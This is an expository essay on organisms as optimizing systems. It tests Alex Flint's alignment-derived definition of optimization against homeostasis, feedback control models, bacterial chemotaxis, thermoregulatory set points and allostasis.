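# Homeostasis, Canalization and Equifinality: Organisms as Optimizing Systems

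## What it means to call an organism an optimizing system

Homeostasis, canalization and equifinality are ways in which living things reach the same state despite disturbance. In homeostasis, an organism actively keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs. For example, blood sugar rises after a meal and falls again within a few hours. Canalization buffers development, so that embryos with somewhat different genes, growing at somewhat different temperatures, still become much the same animal. Equifinality means reaching the same end state from different starting points and by different routes, as when half of a very young sea urchin embryo grows into a whole larva.

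Biologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether these returns show purpose, mechanism or both. *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by Alex Flint for people who work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend), proposes that optimization is robust convergence of this kind. If he is right, a growing tree is an optimizing system in the same sense as a computer program that searches for a minimum. Alignment writers still use the proposal, and posts linked to the essay as recently as May 2026. Judging the proposal requires a little vocabulary and some knowledge of what organisms do.

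### States, attractors and basins

The terms come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a fixed rule. The state of a system is whatever one must know about it now to work out what it will do next. For a child's swing, the state is the angle of the ropes and the speed of the seat. The speed is needed because a swing at the bottom of its arc may be passing through or hanging still. If x stands for the state, the rule has the form dx/dt = f(x), and a trajectory is the succession of states that the rule produces from a given start. The trajectory of a swing that is pulled back and released is a series of arcs, each a little smaller than the last.

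Complexity Explorer's *attractor*, a glossary entry from the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, defines an attractor in nearly these words: a state, or a set of states, towards which a system tends given enough time. The empty swing's attractor is hanging still. An attractor can also be a repeating motion. The pendulum of a wound grandfather clock settles into a swing of a particular width, and if it is pushed a little wider, it returns to that width. Mathematicians call this kind of attractor a limit cycle.

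The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to a given attractor. Complexity Explorer's *basin of attraction* compares it to a river's drainage basin, all the land from which surface water runs down to the same low point. In symbols, the basin of an attractor A is B(A) = {x₀ : the trajectory from x₀ approaches A as t → ∞}. Basins have edges, like the ridge between two rivers. The clock has a second attractor, the pendulum hanging still, and it ends up there if the starting push is too weak.

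A perturbation is a disturbance from outside. Shoving the swing changes its state, and if the new state is in the same basin, the swing still ends where it would have otherwise. Shortening the ropes changes the rule f itself, so the swing may end in a different state.

### Flint's definition and his three measures

Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A configuration is the arrangement of all the matter in the system. For example, a construction crew shut in with materials and a blueprint forms an optimizing system, because if some walls are knocked down at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day. Flint treats the builders and the bricks as one system and does not assume that one part of it is an agent working on the rest.

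His opening example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)² with gradient descent. It starts with a guess x, then repeatedly computes the slope 4x(x² − 2) and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next step starts from the new number, and the program still ends at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed this way.

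Flint includes every number that the machine can represent in the basin, but some of them don't lead to the right answer. A guess of −1 leads to the other minimum, at −1.41421. A guess of 0 stays there because the slope is zero. With his step size, any guess beyond about 22.4 in either direction overshoots by more each time and diverges. The basin is still wide, since every guess from 0.01 to about 15.8 leads to the right answer. Finding its edge takes some arithmetic, and for an organism it generally takes experiments, because nobody has the equation.

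Billiard balls in motion fail the test, because if someone moves one ball, they all come to rest somewhere different. A satellite fails too: nudge it and it stays in its new orbit. (Further on, Flint offers a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which looks like a slip. A limit cycle draws in neighbouring trajectories, as the clock's swing does, and an orbit does not.)

Flint then gives three ways to compare optimizing systems. One is robustness, meaning the number of dimensions along which a system can be disturbed without changing where it is heading, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier stops it. If a robot is added to get the ball down, the barrier no longer matters. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way,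 since one flipped bit in its memory may disable it, while few microscopic changes would keep a ball from rolling downhill.

Duality is how cleanly a system can be split into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but according to Flint, a tree cannot be split this way at all.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory registers will make the robot carry the vase to a new spot, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place. Flint puts the tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all of its cells at once. But if one intervenes while the tree is still a single fertilized cell, a change to one DNA molecule is passed to every cell that descends from it.

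None of these measures has a unit, and counting dimensions requires first deciding what the dimensions are. The measures are good for rough comparisons but probably not for more.

### The tree

Flint's main biological example is a sealed block of space 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil at the bottom, air above and a single tree. The configuration space is every way of arranging the atoms in the block. Almost all of these arrangements are a uniform haze of gas, a tiny fraction contain soil, and a far smaller fraction contain a living tree. The target set consists of the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as it can. Flint attributes the limit on its height to the physics of moving sugars up and down the trunk. The target set has many members because branches can fork in many patterns, but it is tiny compared with the configuration space. The basin is every arrangement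 that contains a viable tree, from a seed in the ground to a full-grown tree.

If someone disturbs a tree by moving some soil, stripping some leaves or sawing off a branch, the tree ends up with a different pattern of branches but still grows to full size. Flint writes that a tree will even sprout a new trunk and grow again after being cut at the base. This is true only of some species, and others die. He adds that no machine at the time could recover from dismemberment on that scale.

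The system stays in the target set only for a time. Full-grown trees age and die, and a sealed block would run out of usable energy in any case. To deal with the energy problem, Flint suggests either assuming an outside power supply or asking only where the system goes up to some time T. For organisms, both seem necessary.

Flint rejects natural selection as the thing that drives the tree towards full size, because he is asking about one tree growing from one seed. Selection may explain how such a seed came to exist, but it is not a physical part of the block, whereas the robot is a physical part of the vase system.

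DNA is a better candidate for the engine. It stays the same throughout the tree's life, and small changes to it can disable the tree, as one would expect of an engine. Flint replies that every cell carries its own copy, so damage to one or a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth. He adds that a strand of DNA does nothing alone, because it needs the cell's machinery to make proteins, and the roots, trunk and leaves to collect water, nutrients and energy.

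The second reply is weaker than it appears. A robot's code also can't do anything without its hardware, and Flint concludes from this that the engine is the whole robot. By the same reasoning, the engine might be the whole tree, with soil and air as the material it works on. A stronger argument for his view is that the tree's material becomes part of the engine, whereas the vase never becomes part of the robot. Carbon from the air becomes leaf, and the new leaf takes in more carbon.

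People usually explain optimization by pointing to an optimizer, a mind or at least a mechanism that has a goal and acts on a world outside itself. The tree matters to the definition because it has no mind (though some plant scientists would dispute this) and, if Flint is right, no separate mechanism either. Flint treats organs the same way. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since the income would stop without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

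Flint considers whether anything can "really" optimize without intending to. He replies that we expect a central mind with intentions because we picture ourselves that way, then sets the question aside and works within his definition. That definition is a stipulation, so someone who thinks optimizing requires an aim can accept everything he writes about the tree and treat it as a counterexample to the definition. Flint does not call the tree an agent, a word he keeps for things like a robot with a destination for its ball. A reviewer of the essay complained that he never explains the difference, and proposed that it was learning.

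### Yudkowsky's measure

Flint contrasts his definition with an older one from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky starts from an agent's preferences over outcomes and a way of counting the outcomes. If p is the share of all possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the actual one, the optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. For example, if only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the optimization power is about 20 bits.

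Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable the outcome is, and Flint by whether the system still reaches that outcome after being disturbed. The two criteria can give different answers. A felled log is a very improbable arrangement of atoms, so it scores very high on Yudkowsky's measure for anyone who wants a log, but it fails Flint's definition because it does not rejoin if someone saws it in two. A mug of coffee meets Flint's definition because it ends at room temperature even if someone reheats it or adds an ice cube. Yudkowsky's score for it is close to zero, since it would have ended there without an optimizer.

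The tree poses a further problem for Yudkowsky's measure because it has no known preferences, so an observer has to supply some, such as "taller is better". Yudkowsky anticipates this, arguing that an observer should credit a system with preferences only when doing so shortens the total description of what is observed. A coin that always lands heads, for example, can be described more simply without them. He writes that describing a system as an optimizer is better than a plain mechanical account when disturbing the system makes its intermediate steps unpredictable but leaves its narrow final outcome predictable. This is close to the criterion Flint proposed twelve years later, but Yudkowsky treats optimization as a matter of what an observer can predict, while Flint treats it as a property of the system.

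### What the definition leaves open

Flint defines an optimizing system at least three times, and a commenter pointed out that the definitions are not equivalent. The opening summary and the introduction require a "small" target set and a "broad" basin, while the formal statement requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. The difference matters for the universe as a whole, which drifts towards maximum entropy. Almost all its possible configurations are already at or near maximum entropy, so its target set is smaller than the basin but not small. The universe therefore counts as an optimizing system under the formal definition but not under the other two. Flint writes that it does not qualify, and then that it might be more accurate to call it an extremely weak optimizing system.

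The same commenter showed that the answer can turn on where one draws the basin. Flint excludes a capped bottle of water because the basin (water inside the bottle) is the same as the target set. Suppose instead that the basin includes water molecules elsewhere in the room, and that the cap lets molecules in and never out. Now the bottle is an optimizing system. Shrink the basin to the water already inside, and the same bottle with the same cap stops being one. (No such cap could work without a supply of energy, but the point about definitions stands.)

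Another commenter asked how the states should be counted. Entropy in a closed box never falls, so when a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box of soil, the end state corresponds to more microscopic arrangements than the initial state did, and the target set is larger than the starting set. The natural solution is to count only the features one cares about, such as the mushroom's shape, and ignore the heat. Yudkowsky had already done this for his own measure, describing optimization as moving disorder from variables that somebody cares about into variables that nobody does. This is reasonable, but it means that a target set is small only relative to somebody's choice of variables.

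The reviewer of the essay called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is pushed but stays inside its basin still reaches the target by the definition of "basin". That is correct when the state includes every atom, but nobody describes an organism that way. A physiologist tracks blood sugar and a few hormones, and a drug or an infection changes the rule that those quantities follow. So the clause is worth keeping for descriptions at that scale.

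An optimizing system can be defined as a physical system that moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of end states, even when disturbed. Applying this definition to an organism raises four questions.

1. What is the target set, and who chose it? "Full-grown tree" was Flint's choice, and "dead tree" would also describe where every tree ends up.
2. Which perturbations does the system absorb, and how large can they be before it leaves the basin?
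3. By what mechanism does it return? Negative feedback, in which a deviation sets off a response that reduces it, is one possibility among several.
4. Does the criterion separate organisms from lifeless things? The mug of coffee has already met it, and so does a marble in a bowl.

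## Homeostasis and the control of internal conditions

A frog slows down when its pond gets cold, but a mouse stays about as active as before because its muscles and nerves stay warm. The French physiologist Claude Bernard, who used frogs to make this point, thought the difference lay in the fluid around the tissues. From the 1850s he taught that an animal's organs live in the blood plasma and the fluid that bathes the cells, rather than in the outside world. He called these fluids the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. He measured the temperature of blood in different vessels and concluded that the tissues make heat and the blood evens it out.

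Physiologists mostly remember one sentence from Bernard's *Leçons sur les phénomènes de la vie*, which was in proof when he died in 1878. That sentence makes the fixity of the internal environment the condition of a free and independent life. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) places it in its context, a classification of organisms by how much their surroundings control them. In Bernard's scheme, seeds have latent life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates have oscillating life, which speeds up and slows down with the weather. Only birds and mammals have constant or free life.

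The word "fixity" overstates how constant Bernard thought internal conditions were. He wrote that the body keeps its oxygen "more or less constant" and that an "ensemble of mechanisms" holds the temperature steady. He cared whether conditions stayed good enough for the tissues to work.

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926 and set the idea out at length in 1929. He chose the Greek prefix for "similar" over the one for "same", to allow for some variation. He avoided "equilibrium" because chemists used it for balanced forces in closed systems, and a body constantly takes in and gives off matter and energy. (Steady states of open systems have a theory of their own, which comes later.)

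Cannon's main example was blood sugar, which normally ranges from 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms begin at about 45, so he called the range from 45 to 70 a margin of safety. Above about 180, sugar spills into the urine. Other substances have their own limits. Horseman (2025), in *Biological Theories in the Domain of Physiology*, cites Cannon's figures for calcium, which show that a fall from 10 to 5 milligrams per decilitre causes convulsions.

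Cannon described two kinds of store that keep blood sugar within its range. In storage by inundation, sugar floods into the loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, then seeps back when the blood has less. In storage by segregation, the liver and muscles convert sugar into glycogen and later break it down again. He also described a series of defences against cold. First, the blood vessels of the skin narrow and hair or feathers trap air. If that isn't enough, adrenaline raises heat production, and then shivering starts. He noted that some quantities vary freely within limits, and that the more elaborate responses start only when a quantity passes its limit.

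Bechtel and Bich stress that neither store involves comparing the blood with a target value, and they conclude that Cannon's homeostasis was broader than negative feedback. They are right about the lack of comparison, but most engineers would still call the glycogen store negative feedback, because sugar turns into glycogen when it is plentiful and back again when it is scarce. Inundation, in which tissue soaks up a surplus much as a sponge does, is a better example of a process that isn't negative feedback.

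### Feedback and purpose

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth connected Cannon's work to engineering. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes him as Cannon's chief collaborator. His co-authors were the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who had spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

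Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies energy for its output, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not because it moves toward no final state. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the remaining distance from the goal controls it, which is negative feedback.

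"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is not quite consistent about whether purposeful behaviour requires feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then describes a snake striking at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct. It defines teleology more strictly, as a synonym for control by negative feedback, and so drops the old idea that a future goal causes present events.

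Their distinction between active and passive behaviour is relevant to the mug of coffee and the marble in a bowl, both of which meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system. A marble rolling to the bottom uses only the energy it gained when someone lifted it, so its behaviour is passive and the question of purpose doesn't arise. A shivering mammal burns its own fuel, so its behaviour is active. The distinction excludes the marble because of where its energy comes from, but Flint's definition does not mention energy.

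Cannon had connected homeostasis with purpose too. According to Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, he acknowledged that his view was teleological, because he believed that bodily processes are directed toward a useful end. For him, that end was the welfare of the whole animal. The cyberneticists located the purpose in the feedback loop itself, and the philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that a loop gets its goal from the larger system it belongs to. Physiologists largely adopted the cyberneticists' narrower view anyway. Arthur Guyton wrote in a 1982 textbook that essentially all the body's control mechanisms work by negative feedback.

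### What feedback does to an error

A toy model of body temperature shows what feedback can do. Let e be the deviation from 37 °C, let u be the body's response (positive when it cools the body), and let d be a steady disturbance such as a cold wind. The deviation changes according to

de/dt = −ae − u − d

where a is how quickly a deviation fades without any help. Take a = 1 and d = 2. With no response, e stops changing when −e − 2 = 0, so the body settles two degrees too cold, at e = −2.

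In proportional control, the response is a multiple of the present error. If u = 9e, then e stops changing when −10e − 2 = 0, so e = −0.2. With a multiple (or gain) of g, the remaining error is −d/(a + g). A gain of 99 reduces it to −0.02, but no gain reduces it to zero, because the wind keeps blowing and proportional control opposes it only while there is an error.

In integral control, the error sets how fast the response changes, so du/dt = ke, where k is a positive constant. This makes u a running total of past errors. It can stop changing only when e = 0, and by then it has reached −2, which exactly cancels the wind. This works for every constant d and doesn't require precise values of the other constants. If a were 3, the proportional controller would leave an error of −0.17, and the integral controller would still leave none.

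Integral control has limits. If the wind strengthens steadily by 0.1 per unit of time and k = 1, the error settles at −0.1, because the total never catches up with the wind. If a = 1 and the body can produce at most 1.5 units of heating against a disturbance of 2, the error is −0.5 under any kind of control. A large k makes the system overshoot. Differentiating the first equation with a = 1 gives e″ + e′ + ke = 0, whose solutions oscillate when k is above 1/4. If the response also follows u with a lag of one time unit, the oscillations grow without limit once k exceeds 2.

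Rosenblueth and colleagues had seen something similar in people with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in deliberate movement. A later section covers deeper limits of feedback.

### Returning to a value and holding it

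Physiologists use "homeostasis" for two properties, and a system can have one without the other. The first is returning to a value after a disturbance pushes the state away from it. The second is keeping that value when conditions change. The toy body with no response has only the first. If e is pushed to +5, or anywhere else, it drifts back to −2, but if the wind doubles, it settles at −4.

| Control | Resting error, d = 2 | Resting error, d = 4 | Returns after a push? |
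|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −4 | Yes |
| Proportional, g = 9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | Yes |
| Integral, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Integral, k = 3, lagged response | 0 | 0 | No |

In the last case the resting value is perfect but the system never rests there, because any push sets off growing swings.

The coffee and the marble return to a resting state after a disturbance, but that state shifts when conditions change. If the room cools by ten degrees, so does the coffee, and tilting the bowl moves the marble. Asking whether a system holds its value when conditions change therefore separates a mammal from these two examples better than asking whether it returns. This test still doesn't separate organisms from lifeless things in general, because a glass of ice water stays at 0 °C in a cool or warm room until the ice melts.

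*Automated Classification of Homeostasis Structure in Input-Output Networks* (Lin, Antoneli and Wang, 2026) describes homeostasis mathematically, starting with a system whose stable equilibrium shifts as an outside condition I changes. The input-output function z(I) gives the resting value of the quantity of interest for each I. Homeostasis means that z stays roughly constant over a range of I. Perfect adaptation means that z does not change at all, so its slope is zero everywhere. Infinitesimal homeostasis, which Martin Golubitsky and Ian Stewart introduced, lies between the two and requires the slope to be zero at one particular value of I.

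For example, if z = 37 + (I − 20)²/100, the slope is zero at I = 20. Moving I from 20 to 21 raises z by 0.01 degrees, while moving it to 30 raises z by 1 degree. The toy body with d as the input has a slope of −1 without control, −0.1 with proportional control and 0 with integral control. So proportional control gives approximate homeostasis without infinitesimal homeostasis at any point.

The advantage of the infinitesimal version is that one can calculate it from the network of influences. The Jacobian matrix is a table of how strongly each variable's rate of change depends on each variable. If one deletes the row for the variable that the outside condition acts on and the column for the output, the slope of z is zero exactly when the determinant of what remains is zero. In the toy body, e is both the variable that the wind acts on and the output, so the only entry left is the dependence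 of du/dt on u. Under integral control, du/dt = ke does not contain u, so the entry is zero whatever the constants are. Under proportional control with a lag, du/dt = 9e − u, so the entry is −1, and the slope is −0.1 as before.

This work also bears on Cannon's view that the body has ways other than feedback to keep internal conditions steady. In large networks, the mathematicians found two ways to make the determinant vanish. One generalizes feedback, and the other generalizes feedforward, in which a disturbance reaches the output by two routes that cancel. If a disturbance of size I raises the output by I along one route and lowers it by cI along the other, the net effect is (1 − c)I, which is zero only if c = 1. With c = 0.9, a tenth of the disturbance gets through. Unlike integral feedback, a simple feedforward arrangement like this needs its constants matched.

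A system can also hold the period of a repeating cycle steady. *Period Homeostasis Near Hopf Bifurcation* (Manns, Best and Golubitsky, 2026) applies the same zero-slope condition to this period. Its example is the circadian clock, whose period stays near 24 hours when the temperature changes. The clock's state is always changing, so looking only for a fixed state would miss this homeostasis.

### A bacterium that adapts exactly

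The best-known test of these ideas involves *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims in short runs broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When it meets an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate, it tumbles less often, so its runs are longer. If the attractant then stays at the same level everywhere, the bacterium returns to its original tumbling rate within minutes. Returning to this rate lets it respond to changes in concentration over a wide range of background levels.

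The tumbling rate depends on how many of the cell's receptor complexes are active. Attractant makes them less active, and methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, make them more active again. The enzyme CheR adds the tags and the enzyme CheB removes them. Earlier models could reproduce exact adaptation only with carefully chosen rate constants. In *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks* (1997), Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model that did not need this, in which CheR works at a constant rate and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. When they changed the rate constants at random, adaptation stayed close to exact in most versions of the model, but the time it took varied a lot.

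A simplified version shows why. Let A be the receptors' activity, m the number of methyl groups, r the rate at which CheR adds them and bA the rate at which CheB removes them. Then

dm/dt = r − bA

and m stops changing only when A = r/b. The amount of attractant does not appear in this value. With r = 1 and b = 5, the resting activity is 0.2. If a dose of attractant pushes it down to 0.05, CheR adds tags faster than CheB removes them, and activity climbs until it is back at 0.2. If the cell has twice as much CheR, so that r = 2, the resting activity becomes 0.4, and the cell should adapt to 0.4 just as exactly.

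Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested this prediction in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1999). They gave bacteria without a working CheR gene a copy whose output they could control, varying the amount of CheR from about half the normal level to about fifty times it. They then tracked swimming cells and compared the tumbling rate of cells that had adapted to a large dose of aspartate with that of cells that had received none. The resting tumbling rate and the time needed to adapt both changed severalfold with the amount of CheR, but the adapted cells still tumbled at the same rate as the untreated cells, within measurement error.

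This is strong evidence for the general design, because exact adaptation that depended on fine-tuning would be very unlikely to persist across a hundredfold range in one component. It is weaker evidence for the particular mechanism, since other networks might also produce exact adaptation.

In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control* (2000), Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that the Barkai–Leibler model is an integral controller. The simplified version can be written as dm/dt = −b(A − r/b), so the number of methyl groups depends on the running total of the error in activity, A − r/b. They also argued that some form of integral control is necessary if adaptation is to be exact without fine-tuning. A bacterium has a limited number of places to attach methyl groups, so the total can't grow forever, and *E. coli* does not adapt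 fully to large doses of the amino acid serine.

In the experiment, changing the amount of one protein also gave the bacterium a new target resting tumbling rate, which it maintained as precisely as the old one. This is one of the clearest examples of retargetability in biology.

### The dispute over set points

Thermostats have a dial, and in the 1960s many physiologists looked for the equivalent in the brain. The leading candidate was the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Warming it set off responses to heat, and damage to it abolished many of the body's responses to heat and cold. In 1965 the physiologist Harold Hammel proposed what he called the law of the controlling system:

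R − R₀ = α(Tₕ − Tₛₑₜ)

Here R is the body's heat production, R₀ its basal level, Tₕ the temperature of the hypothalamus and Tₛₑₜ the set point. For heat production, α must be negative, since the body produces more heat when the hypothalamus is colder. Hammel suggested that neurons insensitive to temperature supplied Tₛₑₜ, and that other neurons compared it with the signal from warm-sensitive ones.

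This is proportional control, which alone would leave a dog slightly cold in a cold room. But Hammel and his colleagues found that the set point rose in the cold. Bechtel and Bich recount in *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (2024) that a dog's Tₛₑₜ was 38.8 °C in a room at 23 °C and 41 °C in one at 13.3 °C. Hammel proposed that cold receptors in the skin raise the set point, which increases heat production even if the brain has not cooled. The toy body can remove its error of −0.2 in the same way, if u = 9(e − s) and the set point s rises by 0.22 when the wind starts.

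Hammel's set point, then, is a number inside the controller, and it has to change for the animal's temperature to stay constant. The term also commonly means the value the animal in fact defends, which an observer can see from outside. Much of the argument over set points seems to come from switching between these meanings. In 2001 a commission of thermal physiologists wrote in its glossary that the term had caused "much confusion", and that a central reference signal "obviously does not exist explicitly" in the system.

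The evidence against a single comparator had been building since the 1970s. Evelyn Satinoff pointed out in 1978 that rats with damage to the preoptic area lose much of their automatic control of temperature but can still regulate it by their behaviour, so something outside that area must also sense temperature and act on it. In 1997 Kazuyuki Kanosue and colleagues described the preoptic area as a collection of separate groups of neurons, each controlling its own response, with no connections between them. Andrej Romanovsky went further, arguing that the neurons that combine temperature signals also carry the output, which leaves no place for a comparison with a stored value. He described temperature control as a federation of independent loops and proposed the term "balance point" to replace "set point".

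Such loops could hold a variable near a value that none of them contains. Suppose that one loop heats the body when it falls below 36.5 °C, and another cools it when it rises above 37.5 °C, each with a gain of 9. In surroundings that would otherwise bring the body to 35 °C, it settles at 36.35 °C. In surroundings that would bring it to 39 °C, it settles at 37.65 °C. The loops reduce a range of four degrees to 1.3, centred on 37 °C, although neither contains that value. Between the two thresholds neither loop acts, which allows the free drift within limits that Cannon described. If the heating loop fails, the cooling loop still works.

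In 2010 Kanosue and his colleagues agreed about the independent loops but objected to giving up the set point. They pointed out that any temperature at which the body settles is a balance point, whether or not anything is regulating it. A person overcome by heat and a person with a fever may both stay at a steady 40 °C, but they respond differently to cooling. The feverish person, cooled a little, will often shiver and reach for a blanket, and the overheated person will not. Ramsay and Woods treat this defense of a temperature as what "set point" means in physiology. They describe the term as a metaphor for a system that behaves as if it had a reference signal, whose value an observer infers from what the animal defends.

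That is a sensible use of the word, and it means that a defended value need not be stored. The bacterium's resting activity is the ratio of two enzymes' rates, and no molecule in the cell records it. Something must still fix the value, whether thresholds or amounts of protein, and the arrangement affects how easily the value can move. A thermostat has one dial, but if several independent loops control body temperature, each threshold would presumably have to shift separately to move the temperature without weakening its defence. Fever manages this because the chemical signals of infection act on several of the loops at once.

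## Allostasis and regulation that anticipates

A healthy man's blood pressure can reach highs and lows in a single day that would worry a doctor. In a recording from 1969, with readings plotted every five minutes, one man's pressure hovered around 110/70 for two hours and fell to 80/50 when he dozed off in a lecture. It jumped to 150/70 when somebody jabbed him with a pin, reached 170/90 during sex and sank as low as 55/30 in his sleep. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling reproduces the recording in his chapter of Schulkin (2004), *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*. He argues that the average pressure only reflects the most frequent demand and isn't a value the body defends.

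Sterling and the biologist Joseph Eyer had named this kind of regulation allostasis, or "stability through change", in 1988. They wrote that an organism stays stable by varying all its internal conditions to match the demands of its surroundings. Ramsay and Woods find three claims in the proposal: the most efficient regulation anticipates needs, the level at which the body holds a variable can and should change with circumstances, and the brain coordinates the responses. The recording supports the second claim better than the first, because a spike after a pinprick is a reaction to it.

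### Fever, hibernation and the daily rhythm

Three other terms overlap with allostasis. Hans Selye, the physiologist who made "stress" a medical word, proposed heterostasis in 1973 for cases in which an outside treatment resets the body to a higher state of defence. In 1986 the circadian biologist Martin Moore-Ede divided homeostasis into a reactive kind, which corrects changes after they happen, and a predictive kind, which prepares for changes that come at predictable times. Nicholas Mrosovsky's rheostasis (1990) is a change in the level that an animal defends, whatever the cause.

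Fever is Mrosovsky's example of reactive rheostasis, since the defended temperature rises in response to infection. Hibernation is his example of the programmed kind. Later work showed that hibernating mammals still regulate their temperature, at a much lower level, although Claude Bernard had thought that their surroundings set it. They also warm themselves from time to time, which lets them clear wastes such as urea. Moore-Ede's main case was the daily rhythm, which runs even in constant surroundings. Human body temperature varies between about 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day. He pointed out that many responses require the body to make particular proteins, which takes hours, so an animal that waits for a change before it starts to respond will respond late.

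Allostasis differs from these terms mostly in that Sterling wanted it to replace homeostasis, whereas Moore-Ede kept the word and Mrosovsky called rheostasis an elaboration of it. Sterling's claim is about how the whole body coordinates its preparation for demand, and fever would count as allostasis only to the extent that the rise in temperature serves a need the body predicts.

### Why acting early helps

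The toy body from the previous section shows why anticipation is useful. Its temperature error e follows de/dt = −e − u − d, where d is a cold wind and u is the response. Suppose each response now takes one unit of time to have any effect, and a wind of d = 2 starts at time 0. Feedback can't affect the error until time 1, when it has already reached −1.26. A gain of 1 is safe but leaves a lasting error of −1, and raising the gain above about 2.3 makes the late corrections swing the temperature more and more widely.

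Feedforward control can act on a sign that the disturbance is coming, without waiting for an error. Suppose the light always fades one unit of time before the wind starts. The controller detects the fading light, estimates the coming wind at 2, and orders u = −2 at once. The heat arrives with the wind, so e stays at 0.

Feedforward control works only as well as its estimate. If the controller expects a wind of 1.5, the error settles at −0.5, and adding feedback with a gain of 1 halves that to −0.25. If the light fades and no wind comes, the body overheats by 2 degrees, or by 1 with feedback. A sensible design therefore uses both, with feedforward making most of the correction and feedback reducing the remaining error.

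The skin's cold receptors, which Hammel invoked, provide a simple form of feedforward, and their signal can be too strong. Armadillos in air at −5 °C shivered until their body temperature was up to 3 °C higher than in mild surroundings, and a later study found that the excess lasted through a three-hour exposure. Ramsay and Woods suggest that cold sensors near the surface kept driving heat production even though the core was already too warm.

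The body also learns to anticipate meals. Ramsay and Woods (2016) describe in *Physiological Regulation* how the pancreas releases a little insulin just before a meal, prompted by the smell of food or the usual hour. Without it, blood sugar rises much further after the meal. If the cues come and the food doesn't, blood sugar can fall too low, which corresponds to the toy body's false alarm.

### Telling anticipation from reaction

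Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and the drop shrinks over repeated doses. The rat may get better at correcting the cold through feedback, or it may learn which surroundings come before the alcohol and start warming itself in anticipation. *Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation* describes an experimental design that separates these explanations. After training, some rats receive the drug with the usual cue and some without it, and others receive a placebo with or without the cue.

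Learning explains the results better than feedback does. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* describes an experiment in which the drop in rats' temperature after alcohol disappeared over eight daily injections. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Feedback can't explain this rise, because there was no cold to correct. In the experiments in *The role of conditional drug responses in tolerance to the hypothermic effects of ethanol*, rats showed tolerance only when they received alcohol in the usual surroundings. Repeated placebo injections also seemed to weaken the tolerance. Feedback was available to the rats in unfamiliar surroundings too, but it did not prevent the drop in temperature.

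Organisms can anticipate change without a brain or individual learning. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell et al., 2009) examines *E. coli*, which tends to encounter the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose as it passes along the gut. Lactose switches on its genes for using maltose, but maltose does not switch on its genes for using lactose. Cells exposed to lactose first did better when maltose arrived. Strains that evolved in the laboratory with lactose but no maltose after it lost the early response.

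That loss suggests that the early response has some disadvantage, and that selection keeps it only where the benefit is greater. If the cross-activation were just an accident of wiring, it would be hard to see why it disappears when the prediction stops being true. Here the correlation between the sugars is encoded in the genes, whereas each rat has to learn about alcohol. So the evidence for anticipation is strong, but it counts against making the brain part of the definition of allostasis.

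### Allostatic load

Holding a variable away from its earlier level wears on the body when responses such as stress hormones stay active for a long time. Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar proposed the term "allostatic load" for this wear in 1993. David Goldstein compares an inefficient case to a flat in which the furnace and the air conditioner run at the same time. The temperature may be comfortable, but the fuel bill and the wear on both machines are high.

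Rats given nitrous oxide repeatedly may be an example of anticipatory regulation that causes an error of its own. The gas cools rats at first, but after repeated exposure, the rats in *Predicting Addictive Vulnerability* became too warm while still breathing it, because their bodies had overcompensated for the cooling.

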